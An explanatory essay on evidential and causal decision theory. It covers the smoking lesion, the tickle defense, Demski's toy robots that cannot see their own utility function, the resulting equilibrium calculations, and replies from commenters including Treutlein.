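# Evidential agents that do not know their own utility function, and the tickle defense

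## The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. Its two leading theories are evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had performed them, and causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks them by what they would bring about. The rankings usually coincide, since an act is usually evidence for an outcome because it causes that outcome. They can differ when an act is only a symptom of some earlier condition. In the standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent seems bound to refuse to smoke in this case, and critics have long held this against EDT.

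Proponents of the tickle defense, a well-known reply, argue that an agent who knows her own desires already has any evidence about the lesion that her act could give her, so smoking is no further bad news. The defense therefore works only to the extent that the agent knows her own desires. Abram Demski's online essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), which presents a case against EDT, describes agents that calculate with their desires but have no beliefs about what those desires are.

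### The two formulas

Under both theories the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the products for each act, and picks the act with the highest total. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the two sums in a way that makes them easy to compare. Let a be an act, s a state of the world, and u(a, s) the utility of doing a in s. Then:

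EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

Only the probability differs. P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability: take the cases in which the agent does a, and ask in what share of them s holds. Every link between a and s counts, whatever its source. (If the agent is certain not to do a, this probability has no value, and in the formal statement by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, an EDT agent leaves such an act out of consideration.)

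The expression do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, denotes the act a treated as an outside intervention. To use it, the agent needs a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. She cuts the arrows that run into the act, sets the act to a, and updates only the variables downstream of it. The act then carries no evidence about its own causes, and P(s | do(a)) equals P(s) for any state s that the act cannot influence.

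Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that a sensible woman took the $1 bill, you would infer by conditional probability that she had a reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. If you instead imagine moving her hand to the $1 bill, no strange man appears and she is $99 worse off.

### A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer

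Yudkowsky and Soares credit the smoking lesion to a 1980 work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In their version, 99 percent of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. In a textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, smoking is worth +1 and cancer −10, and the chance of cancer is 80 percent for someone who smokes and 20 percent for someone who abstains.

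An invented population of 160 people yields those two percentages. Half have the lesion. Everyone with the lesion feels a desire to smoke, and nobody else does. Nine in ten people with the lesion get cancer, compared with one in ten of those without it. A few people who want to smoke can't afford to, and a few who don't want to smoke do it for company.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to smoke (lesion) | 70 people, 63 cancers (90%) | 10 people, 9 cancers (90%) |
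| No desire (no lesion) | 10 people, 1 cancer (10%) | 70 people, 7 cancers (10%) |
| Everyone | 80 people, 64 cancers (80%) | 80 people, 16 cancers (20%) |

Now take an agent who would enjoy smoking and who knows these figures. If she follows EDT in the simplest way, she reads her probabilities off the bottom row:

V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.8 = −7

V(abstain) = 0 − 10 × 0.2 = −2

So she abstains. If she follows CDT, she notes that smoking has no influence on the lesion or the cancer, so that her chance of cancer is the overall rate of 80 in 160 whichever act she imagines:

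U(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4

U(abstain) = 0 − 10 × 0.5 = −5

So she smokes. This doesn't depend on the overall rate being one half. For any chance p, smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 10p and abstaining has −10p, so smoking is better by 1.

Most people side with the CDT agent. Abstaining avoids evidence of cancer but does nothing to prevent cancer, and the philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of endorsing "an irrational policy of managing the news". As an objection to EDT, the case also lacks a weakness of Newcomb's problem, the older example that divides the theories. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if and only if she predicted that you would leave a visible $1,000 beside it. EDT agents leave the $1,000 and nearly always get the million. CDT agents take both, because the contents of the box are already fixed, and nearly always get only $1,000.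 An evidentialist can then ask the CDT agent why she isn't rich. Demski observes that this challenge doesn't work against the smokers. EDT agents have the lesion as often as CDT agents do and only smoke less.

### The tickle defense

The defense begins from how the lesion does its work. In the story it makes people smoke by making them want to. Our agent can notice whether she wants to before she decides anything, and if she does, she learns that she belongs in the top row of the table. This is terrible news, since it raises her chance of cancer from 50 to 90 percent. But the news has now arrived, and it arrived with the desire. Along the top row the cancer rate is 90 percent among those who smoke and 90 percent among those who abstain, so her act has nothing to add. Redoing the EDT sum with what she knows gives:

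V(smoke | desire) = 1 − 10 × 0.9 = −8

V(abstain | desire) = 0 − 10 × 0.9 = −9

She smokes, preferring it by a margin of 1, as she did under CDT. For someone who notices no desire, the cancer rate is 10 percent in both cells of the middle row, so her act is no evidence about cancer either. She has no reason to start smoking because it gives her no pleasure.

The desire screens off smoking from cancer, meaning that once you know whether someone has the desire, learning whether they smoke gives you no further evidence about whether they will get cancer. In the table, P(cancer | desire and smoking) = P(cancer | desire) = 0.9. The desire can screen off smoking even if it doesn't track the lesion perfectly. If some people with the lesion lacked the desire and some people without the lesion had it, the cancer rates in the two rows would be closer together than 90 and 10 percent, but each would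 still be the same for smokers and abstainers, so long as the lesion affected smoking only through the desire.

A "tickle" is a noticeable signal of the hidden condition, and a given lesion might not produce one. Ellery Eells, who developed the defense in the early 1980s, wanted an argument that did not depend on an itch or craving. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumes that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this about herself. Once she also knows what her beliefs and desires are, her act gives her no further evidence about the hidden cause. Huttegger calls a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle". The argument also covers Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent with a metatickle would take both the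 box and the $1,000. Evidentialists who like EDT because it earns the million will therefore not want this defense.

Critics have attacked several of Eells's assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know her beliefs and desires but doubt that she chooses by maximizing expected utility, so her choice could still surprise and inform her. Eells answered with a version of the defense in which the agent keeps updating while she deliberates. Howard Sobel replied that even this version does not make evidential and causal decision theory agree in every case. Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also guide agents who lack this self-knowledge altogether.

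That last assumption, that the agent knows the desires that drive her choice, is central to everything that follows. This knowledge lets her pick a row of the table. An agent who cannot tell whether she wants to smoke is left with the bottom row, with 80 percent against 20, and with the original verdict of −7 against −2. She can use the +1 for smoking in her calculation without having any belief about it, just as a thermostat turns the heating on according to its setting without having beliefs about what the setting is. People generally have both the desire and some knowledge of it, which is why the defense sounds so natural in the human case.

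Soares and Levinstein do not use the smoking lesion to argue against EDT, partly because it needs an agent who is unsure of her own desires and partly because of the tickle defense. They use a blackmail letter instead. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether it does, and sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if you have no termites and will pay, or have termites and will refuse. Once you receive the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites. An EDT agent therefore pays, even if she knows her own desires, although paying does nothing about termites.

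Demski had long thought this was the main effective argument against EDT, but he also thinks an evidentialist can escape it by going "updateless", by which he means choosing a whole policy at the start of the agent's life instead of deciding case by case. Judged from the start, a policy of paying doesn't change the odds of termites and costs $1,000 whenever a letter comes, so the agent adopts a policy of refusing. Demski wanted a case that would be a problem even for an updateless EDT agent, so he returned to the smoking lesion.

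### Why the standard problem is ill-posed

Demski argues that the standard smoking lesion problem contradicts itself, so it had to be repaired first. In the standard story, people with the lesion smoke more than people without it. But if these people are EDT agents, and EDT agents do not smoke when smoking is a bad sign, then those with the lesion smoke no more than anyone else.

Suppose all 160 people in the table follow EDT and reason from its bottom row, as the critic of EDT assumes they will. Then all 160 abstain. The left-hand column is empty, so there are no cases from which to estimate P(cancer | smoke), and the right-hand column holds all 160 people, 80 of whom get cancer. Now suppose a few of them still smoke by accident, equally often with the lesion and without it. Half of these accidental smokers will get cancer, which is the rate for everyone, so smoking is no longer evidence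 of cancer. The EDT sum becomes −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, so EDT agents ought to smoke. The 80 percent figure that the argument started from described people who were not following EDT.

If the agent is the only follower of EDT among 159 ordinary people who smoke when they feel like it, as a critic might suggest, it is hard to see why their frequencies should apply to her. Their smoking is correlated with the lesion because they act on their desire to smoke. She chooses by calculation, and if the calculation gives the same result with or without the lesion, her choice is no evidence about the lesion. If the lesion does change the result, it must do so by changing her probabilities or her utilities, and an agent who can see those can use the tickle defense again.

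Demski points out that *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes a similar observation about the Murder Lesion, a case that Soares and Levinstein take from James Joyce. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, which leaves the country much worse off. Only one in ten people without the lesion shoots, and they always hit. Soares and Levinstein defend a third theory, functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of her own decision procedure would have the best results. That procedure is a fixed function, so it can return only one answer for a given utility function, set of probabilities and causal map. Drawing an arrow from the lesion to that answer would contradict the description of the case.

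They make this point only for their own theory. They allow that a CDT agent may accept the story as complete, because she may think of herself as intervening directly on her act. The observation is therefore narrower than Demski's complaint, which concerns EDT agents and the frequencies they produce. It does show how a hidden cause could still influence the decision. A lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns for given inputs, but it can change the inputs, including the utility function.

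A repaired case must meet two conditions. People with the lesion, or whatever replaces it, must still smoke more than people without it even when everyone follows EDT, and the agent must be unable to observe the cause of this difference. These conditions are hard to meet together. If all the agents use the same formula, the correlation can survive only if the cause changes some number in the calculation, and we would normally expect an agent to know the numbers in her own calculation.

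Demski was working from an idea he half remembered from an academic paper on CDT that he could not trace. The idea was that an ideal agent, who could condition on every input to her decision, would make the same choice under CDT and EDT. Ordinary agents cannot condition on everything, so cutting arrows with do(a) makes up for the screening off they cannot do themselves. To try this out, he needed an agent whose choice depends on an input that never enters her beliefs, and he chose the utility function as that input.

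## The smoking robots: how an evidential agent goes wrong when it cannot read its own utility function

The agents in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* are robots. Some of them like smoking, but none of them knows whether it does. (To steelman an argument is to build its strongest version, often for a side you don't take.) When Demski wrote the essay, he found it plausible that a suitably updateless form of EDT could handle every case he had seen that seemed to call for causal reasoning.

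### An agent in two parts

Each robot has an epistemic module, which holds its beliefs, and a decision module, which ranks its acts. An EDT robot's beliefs are a probability distribution over ways the world might be. A CDT robot also has beliefs about causes. Only the decision module can access the utility function.

When the robot faces a choice, the epistemic module supplies the probability of each outcome given each act. The decision module combines these probabilities with the utilities and picks the act with the highest total. The robot therefore does everything that the formula for EDT or CDT requires, using its true utilities. But the epistemic module doesn't receive the utilities or the totals, and the robot can't look up its utility function because it has no access to its source code.

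The robot can still learn about its utility function from its own behavior, much as a stranger could. If robots that like smoking do it more than other robots, then a robot that finds itself smoking should conclude that it probably likes smoking. An EDT robot draws this conclusion before it acts, because it evaluates smoking by supposing that it smokes and working out what else is then likely to be true.

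For the tickle defense to work, the robot would need to know whether it values smoking before it considered the act. A person who wants a cigarette notices the craving and can condition on it. A smoke-loving robot can't do this, because its decision module assigns smoking a positive utility but its beliefs include nothing about that utility. Ellery Eells's more general version of the defense, which replaces the craving with the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, fails for the same reason. His later idea that the agent updates during deliberation doesn't help either, because a robot that could observe itself leaning towards smoking would have the introspection that Demski has ruled out.

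### The hunter and the payoffs

Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which assign +10 to smoking. The other half are non-smoke-lovers, which assign it −1 because they get no benefit from smoking and have to pay for something to smoke. Both types assign −100 to their own destruction.

A hunter destroys every smoke-lover and spares every non-smoke-lover. He identifies the smoke-lovers from a list of their serial numbers and ignores whether a robot smokes. The robots can't remove or hide their serial numbers, and they have never seen the list, so a robot can't infer its type from its own number.

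| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Every robot knows the whole table, the proportions of the two types, and the hunter's rule, but not which rows of the table apply to it.

The robot's type corresponds to the lesion, and the hunter corresponds to the cancer. In the standard story, nobody could explain why EDT agents with the lesion would smoke more than those without it. Here, the type changes a number in the calculation, so two robots can follow the same rule with the same beliefs and still act differently.

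In either column of the table, a smoke-lover does 10 better by smoking and a non-smoke-lover does 1 worse. This makes the case simple for CDT robots. In their causal map, one arrow runs from the utility function to the act and another runs from the utility function, by way of the hunter's list, to destruction. Treating the act as an intervention removes the first arrow, so the chance of destruction is 50 percent whichever act the robot imagines. A smoke-lover calculates:

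U(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40

U(abstain) = 0 − 100 × 0.5 = −50

A non-smoke-lover gets −51 for smoking and −50 for abstaining. So under CDT the smoke-lovers smoke and the non-smoke-lovers don't, although none of them knows its type.

On these payoffs, an EDT robot that knew its type would make the same choice as a CDT robot that didn't. A smoke-lover that knew its type would expect to be destroyed whatever it did, so it would compare −90 for smoking with −100 for abstaining, and smoke. A non-smoke-lover would compare −1 for smoking with 0 for abstaining, and abstain. This fits the idea Demski had half remembered, that cutting arrows makes up for the screening off an agent can't do for itself.

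### Why the robots can't all abstain and the smoke-lovers can't all smoke

An EDT robot that doesn't know its type needs the probability that it is a smoke-lover given that it smokes. That probability depends on how many robots of each type smoke, which depends on what EDT recommends to them. We therefore have to look for a self-consistent pattern of behavior, one that the robots reproduce when they know it and calculate from it. Demski compares this to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player would do better by changing strategy alone.

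He also assumes that the robots explore, meaning that each robot takes each act with some small probability ε, whatever the result of its calculation. There are therefore always a few robots of each type that smoke, and the conditional probabilities are always defined.

Let x be the share of smoke-lovers among the robots that smoke, and y the share of smoke-lovers among the robots that abstain. Since the hunter destroys exactly the smoke-lovers, x and y are also the chances of destruction given each act. A smoke-lover that follows EDT calculates:

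V(smoke) = 10 − 100x

V(abstain) = −100y

A smoke-lover prefers to smoke if x − y is less than 0.1, meaning that smoking raises its estimated chance of destruction by less than ten percentage points. For a non-smoke-lover, the expected utility of smoking is −1 − 100x, so it prefers to smoke only if x − y is below −0.01, meaning that smoking lowers its estimated chance of destruction by more than one percentage point.

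Smoking can be good news only if non-smoke-lovers smoke more often than smoke-lovers. This can't happen in a stable pattern, because smoking is worth 11 more to a smoke-lover than to a non-smoke-lover, so whenever non-smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, every smoke-lover would too. Non-smoke-lovers therefore smoke only when they explore, at the rate ε. We still need to find how often smoke-lovers smoke.

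Suppose that smoke-lovers, too, smoke only when they explore. Smoking is then equally common in both types and carries no information about a robot's type, so x and y are both 0.5. A smoke-lover gets −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, exactly as under CDT, and decides to smoke. All the other smoke-lovers make the same calculation, so they no longer smoke only when they explore.

Suppose instead that every smoke-lover chooses to smoke. Almost all smokers are then smoke-lovers and almost all abstainers are not, so x is close to 1 and y is close to 0. A smoke-lover gets about −90 for smoking and about 0 for abstaining. Every smoke-lover therefore abstains, which contradicts this assumption too.

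### Smoking slightly more often than chance

The smoke-lovers must settle somewhere in between, at a rate of smoking that leaves them indifferent. That requires x − y = 0.1. If smoking is rare, the abstainers are nearly the whole population, half of which are smoke-lovers, so y is about 0.5 and x must be about 0.6. With equal numbers of the two types, and r as the rate at which smoke-lovers smoke:

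x = r / (r + ε) = 0.6

r = 1.5ε

Take a population of 20,000 robots, and let the exploration rate be 1 in 500.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lovers | 30 | 9,970 |
| Non-smoke-lovers | 20 | 9,980 |
| Share of smoke-lovers | 60% | just under 50% |

A smoke-lover that knows these figures gets 10 − 60 = −50 for smoking and almost exactly −50 for abstaining. A non-smoke-lover gets −61 for smoking and −50 for abstaining. Exploration alone would have made 20 of the 10,000 smoke-lovers smoke, so only about ten smoke because they want to.

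Ten smoke-lovers smoke for this reason, while thousands of others with the same beliefs and utilities do not. To explain the difference, Demski suggests imagining a very small amount of noise in the robots' calculations, so that a near-tie occasionally comes out in favor of smoking. Since this happens rarely, the true totals must very slightly favor abstaining.

This equilibrium is stable. If smoke-lovers smoked at twice the exploration rate, two thirds of smokers would be smoke-lovers, the value of smoking would fall to about −57, and they would cut back. At only 1.2 times the exploration rate, the value would be about −45, and more of them would smoke. The equilibrium is also unique, because x rises and y falls as smoke-lovers smoke more, so the difference between them passes through 0.1 only once.

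The result does not depend on exploration, a somewhat artificial assumption, although the exact rate at which smoke-lovers smoke does. Non-smoke-lovers who smoke at random make smoking a weaker sign of being a smoke-lover, which is why a few smoke-lovers smoke. Without this random smoking, anyone who smoked would certainly be a smoke-lover, and smoking would be worth −90 against −50 for abstaining. No robot would smoke, so the probability of destruction given smoking would be undefined, and an EDT agent that ignores acts it never takes would keep abstaining. Exploration therefore makes the problem well-defined and, if anything, makes the robots behave slightly better. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the rate at which smoke-lovers smoke.

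The robots must also be unable to tell an exploratory cigarette from one they have chosen. Only smoke-lovers choose to smoke, so a robot that could distinguish the two would take a chosen cigarette as proof that the hunter was coming, and would be even less willing to smoke than the robots in Demski's case.

### When smoke-lovers are rare or common

Demski states the equilibrium without working out the rate. A commenter on the essay worked it out for any proportion of smoke-lovers and confirmed the answer with a short simulation. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers in the population. The answer depends on whether n is below or above 0.9, and in both cases it is an approximation for small ε.

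If n is below 0.9, smoking is rare in equilibrium. Abstainers then resemble the population as a whole, so y is about n, and indifference requires x to be n + 0.1. Writing k for the number of times ε at which smoke-lovers smoke:

x = nk / (nk + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

Solving for k gives:

k = (n + 0.1)(1 − n) / (n(0.9 − n)) = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

With n = 0.5 the last fraction is 1/2, which gives 1.5 again.

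If n is above 0.9, this solution is impossible, because x would have to be greater than 1. A robot in such a population is already at least 90 percent sure that the hunter will destroy it. Smoking can raise that figure by at most ten points, which costs the robot less than the 10 it gains from smoking. Smoke-lovers therefore start to smoke in large numbers, and as they do, abstaining becomes a better sign. Practically every smoker is now a smoke-lover, so smoking is worth −90. Abstaining is also worth −90 once nine in ten abstainers are smoke-lovers. If p is the probability that a smoke-lover smokes:

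y = n(1 − p) / (n(1 − p) + 1 − n) = 0.9

p = 10 − 9/n

For example, with 95 smoke-lovers and 5 non-smoke-lovers, 45 smoke-lovers must abstain to make up nine tenths of the 50 abstainers. The other 50, or 53 percent of the smoke-lovers, smoke.

| Share of smoke-lovers | How often a smoke-lover smokes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25ε |
| 50% | 1.5ε |
| 80% | 2.25ε |
| 95% | 53% |
| 99% | 91% |

Smoke-lovers therefore give up nearly all their smoking over most of the range, not just at Demski's equal split. They resume only when they are so numerous that a robot has little left to learn about its fate. If every robot were a smoke-lover, a robot would learn nothing from smoking, and EDT would recommend it.

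The size of the pleasure affects how often smoke-lovers smoke less than one might expect. If smoking were worth +40 to a smoke-lover, with everything else unchanged and equal numbers of the two types, smoke-lovers would be indifferent between smoking and not smoking when 90 percent of smokers were smoke-lovers. They would then smoke at nine times the exploration rate, which is still under 2 percent of the time if exploration is 1 in 500. The rest of the time, each would forgo a benefit worth two fifths as much as its survival.

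### What the abstainers lose

The hunter destroys every smoke-lover whichever theory the robots follow. Nearly all smoke-lovers smoke first under CDT and end up with −90, while nearly all abstain under EDT and end up with −100. Non-smoke-lovers get about 0 under either theory, since they smoke only when they explore. So smoke-lovers do about 10 worse under EDT, and no one does better.

An EDT robot is right that smoking should raise its estimate of being a smoke-lover, since 60 percent of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers. Its mistake is to treat this as a reason to abstain. A smoke-lover that abstains gives up 10 points only to keep its estimate at 50 percent instead of letting it rise to 60. Demski remarks that EDT agents sometimes have a motive to avoid acts that would give information about their utility function, as the smoke-lovers do here. David Lewis's complaint about managing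 the news fits them exactly. Nearly all of them also remain ignorant of their utility function, because a robot learns almost nothing from abstaining when every robot abstains. A CDT robot that smokes enjoys the cigarette and learns that it is almost certainly a smoke-lover.

There is a further sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose a smoke-lover could look at the hunter's list before choosing. If it found its number there, its decision module would compare −90 with −100 and favor smoking. If it did not find its number, which the epistemic module thinks just as likely, its decision module would compare +10 with 0 and again favor smoking. The robot would smoke whatever it read, yet it abstains because it hasn't read anything. (A smoke-lover's number is always on the list, of course, and it is odd for the robot to apply a smoke-lover's utilities to a case in which it would not be a smoke-lover.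 Johannes Treutlein, another commenter, makes this oddity the basis of an objection to the whole setup.)

In Newcomb's problem, evidentialists can ask CDT agents why they aren't rich. CDT agents can reply that the predictor offered them a worse choice. Their box was already empty, so the best they could do was take the $1,000. With the robots, CDT agents are better off, and EDT agents can't make a similar reply. The hunter's list contains the same robots under both theories. A smoke-lover that follows EDT has the same options and the same fate as one that follows CDT, and it does worse only because of what it chose.

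An evidentialist might answer that abstainers do better on average than smokers. In the population of 20,000, the 50 robots that smoke average −54.4 and those that abstain average about −50, each by its own utility function, so an EDT agent that wants to be among the better-off robots should apparently abstain. But smokers do worse on average only because a larger share of them are smoke-lovers. Among the smoke-lovers, those that smoke are better off by 10. In Newcomb's problem, people who leave the $1,000 do better than people who take it, and EDT agents do better than CDT agents, so comparing acts and comparing theories both favor EDT. With the robots, abstainers do better than smokers, but EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. Someone who wants to defend EDT by its results has to explain why the comparison between acts should count and the comparison between theories should not, and it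 is hard to see why a smoke-lover would find that explanation attractive.

### Choosing a policy at birth

These problems would not trouble an evidentialist much if going updateless fixed them. Demski reports that the common opinion he had observed favored building something like an updateless version of CDT, but he thought nobody had adequately shown that this was better than an updateless version of EDT. Going updateless helps an EDT agent with the termite letter because the agent chooses from an earlier position, before any letter has arrived to mislead it.

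The robots have no such position to go back to, or at least, according to Demski, no helpful one. A new robot already has its utility function, and its epistemic module already has no access to it. The robot receives no letter or other news between its creation and its decision. If smoke-lovers adopt a policy of smoking more often than non-smoke-lovers do, then adopting that policy is bad news when the robot is created, just as smoking is bad news later, so the calculation gives the same answer as before. Going back further, to before the robot had a utility function, wouldn't help, because the robot would then have nothing to rank policies with. Demski concluded that this case seems to need CDT.

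A commenter objected that Demski's claim depends on what a policy is allowed to contain. Demski is right if a policy must be a self-sufficient program, with every instruction written out in advance. But if the program can call the robot's "utility estimator", the component that returns its true utilities, robots of both types could adopt the same policy of following CDT with whatever utilities the estimator returns. If everyone adopted this policy, adopting it would reveal nothing about a robot's type. Smoke-lovers would then smoke and non-smoke-lovers would not, without either having to find out its type first. The commenter admitted that there were also worse equilibria, in which non-smoke-lovers stay with EDT and smoke-lovers switch to CDT only some of the time, but attributed them to a peculiarity of the example, in which smoke-lovers have a reason to switch and non-smoke-lovers have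 no reason either way.

Demski replied that non-smoke-lovers do have a reason not to switch. A non-smoke-lover's epistemic module assigns an even chance to the estimator favoring smoking, in which case the robot will smoke, and its decision module counts smoking as a loss of 1. Even if the shared policy reveals nothing, the robot therefore values it at −50.5, compared with −50 for a policy of never smoking. This small difference is enough to make non-smoke-lovers drop the shared policy. Demski pointed out that they would rather switch to CDT with a non-smoke-loving utility function written in by hand. But writing that function in would be evidence of the robot's type, and he thought this would probably cancel out any reason for switching.

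Once the non-smoke-lovers have abandoned the shared policy, adopting it becomes a sign of being a smoke-lover, which gives the smoke-lovers a reason to abandon it too. To extend the example, suppose the robots choose between never smoking, always smoking and the shared policy, and exploration leads a fraction ε of each type to each of the last two. Almost every robot never smokes, and a smoke-lover values that option at about −50. Under the shared policy a robot smokes exactly when it is a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values the policy at −90 times the share of smoke-lovers among the robots that adopt it. The two options are about equally good when that share is five ninths. Smoke-lovers then adopt the shared policy only 1.25 times as often as they would through exploration alone, so access to the estimator barely improves their position.

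The commenter accepted Demski's correction and added that things get even stranger if an agent doesn't commit permanently to its policy, because it then can't trust its future self. Demski had also considered letting robots write a strategy for switching between the estimator and a handwritten utility function. He doubted this would achieve anything, since choosing any policy useful to a robot would also reveal too much about its motives.

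### Demski's own reservations

Demski acknowledges that his robots have "an obviously bad agent design". He would have preferred an example without this flaw but didn't have one. He still thought the design was a realistic extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, and not a particularly bad model of part of people's ignorance about their own values. He offers the case as a toy example of what can happen when an agent has no beliefs about an important input to its decisions.

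It is therefore unclear how far the result extends. Demski thinks it quite plausible that the result depends entirely on the particular kind of ignorance he gave the robots. If so, the remedy would be to build agents that know their utility functions, without changing EDT. But other kinds of self-ignorance that are harder to avoid may lead to the same mistake. In that case, someone might be able to prove that CDT does better than EDT whenever an agent can't condition on all the inputs to its decision. Demski hoped that such a proof might even persuade an EDT agent.

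The robot example supports a general result of this kind less than it first appears to. CDT recommends the right action to robots that don't know their type, but only because smoking is better for a smoke-lover by 10 whether or not the hunter destroys it. Treutlein changed the payoffs so that a smoke-lover should smoke only if the hunter is coming, and argued that the CDT robots are then the ones that choose badly.

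## The reply that causal decision theory fails under the same ignorance

Treutlein argued in a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that if Demski can use a robot's ignorance of its utility function to construct a counterexample to EDT, someone else can use it to construct one to CDT. The smoking robots would then give no reason to prefer one theory to the other. Treutlein's variant keeps the hunter, the list of serial numbers and the equal numbers of the two types, and changes only what the robots want.

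### A pleasure that suits only the doomed

In the variant, no robot cares whether it lives or dies. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, but unless the hunter destroys it first, it later gets sick and loses 100 utility. A non-smoke-lover doesn't want to smoke in any case.

| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
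| Non-smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so every smoke-lover would in fact gain 10 by smoking. A smoke-lover that follows CDT can't see this. It thinks it has an even chance of being either type, and imagining itself smoking doesn't change that:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

Abstaining is worth 0, so it abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT supposes that it smokes and asks what kind of robot would do that. Non-smoke-lovers lose 100 by smoking whatever the hunter does, so they never have a reason to smoke. A robot that smokes is therefore almost certainly a smoke-lover:

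V(smoke) ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

So the EDT robot smokes and gets 10, while the CDT robot gets 0. Non-smoke-lovers get 0 under both theories. Smoke-lovers therefore do 10 better under EDT here, whereas in Demski's case, with the same hunter and the same list, they did 10 better under CDT. Anyone who counted Demski's case against EDT because its followers ended up worse off has to count this one against CDT.

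The missing information matters in Treutlein's case but not in Demski's, where a CDT robot loses nothing by ignoring what its act would reveal. In Treutlein's, the right act depends on the list, and the CDT robot has only the population figures. It would smoke if more than nine robots in ten were smoke-lovers. But Treutlein suspects that for any robot not certain of its type from the start, some payoffs will make CDT abstain wrongly. With 99 smoke-lovers in every 100 robots, for example, raising the loss from 90 to 1,000 is enough, since the expected value of smoking is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1.

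Treutlein also doubts Demski's half-remembered idea that CDT makes up for what an EDT agent can't condition on. He says an EDT agent that can't condition on something leaves that information out, which is not a problem in itself. He also doesn't think a mistaken causal map explains CDT's failure in his variant.

Philosophers had already raised problems for CDT using cases where an act is evidence about whether it will succeed. According to Mohajeri (2023), Andy Egan gave a recipe in 2007 for converting Newcomb problems into counterexamples to CDT, and his argument led others to formulate several new decision theories. In the Murder Lesion case, a CDT agent who considers shooting the despot puts her chance of having the lesion at one in five, the rate in the population, although on the figures given earlier two thirds of the people who shoot have it. Shooting is therefore evidence that the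 shot will fail, and CDT ignores this evidence. In Treutlein's variant, the act is evidence that it will succeed, which CDT also ignores.

### Where the evidence comes from

EDT succeeds in the variant only if other smoke-lovers smoke. Suppose the robots explore, as Demski's do, and let x again be the share of smoke-lovers among the robots that smoke. Smoking is then worth 100x − 90 to a smoke-lover, which is positive only if x is above 0.9.

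If smoke-lovers smoke only when they explore, x is 0.5 and smoking is worth −40, exactly as under CDT, so they go on abstaining. If nearly all of them smoke, x is close to 1 and smoking is worth nearly 10, so they go on smoking. A population of EDT robots whose smoke-lovers start out smoking at less than nine times the exploration rate never discovers that they should smoke. Smoking becomes more attractive here as more smoke-lovers smoke, whereas in Demski's original case it becomes less attractive.

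Treutlein's argument leaves out exploration. A robot that could tell cigarettes smoked by choice from those smoked as exploration could reason as he describes, because only a smoke-lover would ever choose to smoke.

EDT's dependence on what other smoke-lovers do also weakens the complaint that CDT ignores good evidence. If every robot follows CDT, the smoke-lovers abstain, and the few exploratory smokers are split evenly between the two types. Smoking is then no evidence of a robot's type. An EDT robot that joined this population and relied on its frequencies would also calculate −40 for smoking and abstain. The evidence that CDT ignores exists only in a population where smoke-lovers already smoke.

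### The magic sword

Another commenter replied that the CDT robot is right to abstain, and retold the variant to make this easier to accept. The commenter first corrected one payoff, saying that a non-smoke-lover that smokes and is then destroyed should get 0 instead of −100, presumably because it doesn't live long enough to get sick.

In the retelling, a kingdom contains good people and evil people, who don't necessarily know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person who wields it to heroic deeds, which are worth 10 to someone good and nothing to someone evil. If an evil person wields it, it makes her extremely itchy for the rest of her life, which everyone counts as −100. By a good person's values, taking the sword is therefore worth +10 if the wielder is good and −90 if the wielder is evil. By an evil person's values, it is worth 0 if the wielder is good and −100 if the wielder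 is evil. Leaving the sword alone is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose a good person doesn't know she is good and believes that most people in the kingdom are evil. The commenter thinks she clearly should leave the sword alone, since as far as she knows she is probably evil and would itch for life. If she believes that most people are good, which on these payoffs has to mean more than nine in ten, she should take it. CDT gives this advice in both cases.

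The commenter also explains why abstaining can look wrong. A human in this position might imagine wielding the sword unharmed, notice a warm feeling, and reason that an evil person wouldn't have had it. She could then take the sword safely. The commenter calls this feeling side-channel information, meaning evidence from a source that the problem doesn't contain. It is a tickle, which Demski's robots don't have. The commenter imagines a society so bad at introspection that people learn about their own decision-making only by seeing what they decide, and in which no one has faced an earlier choice on which good and evil people differ. In that society, the case for leaving the sword seems strong.

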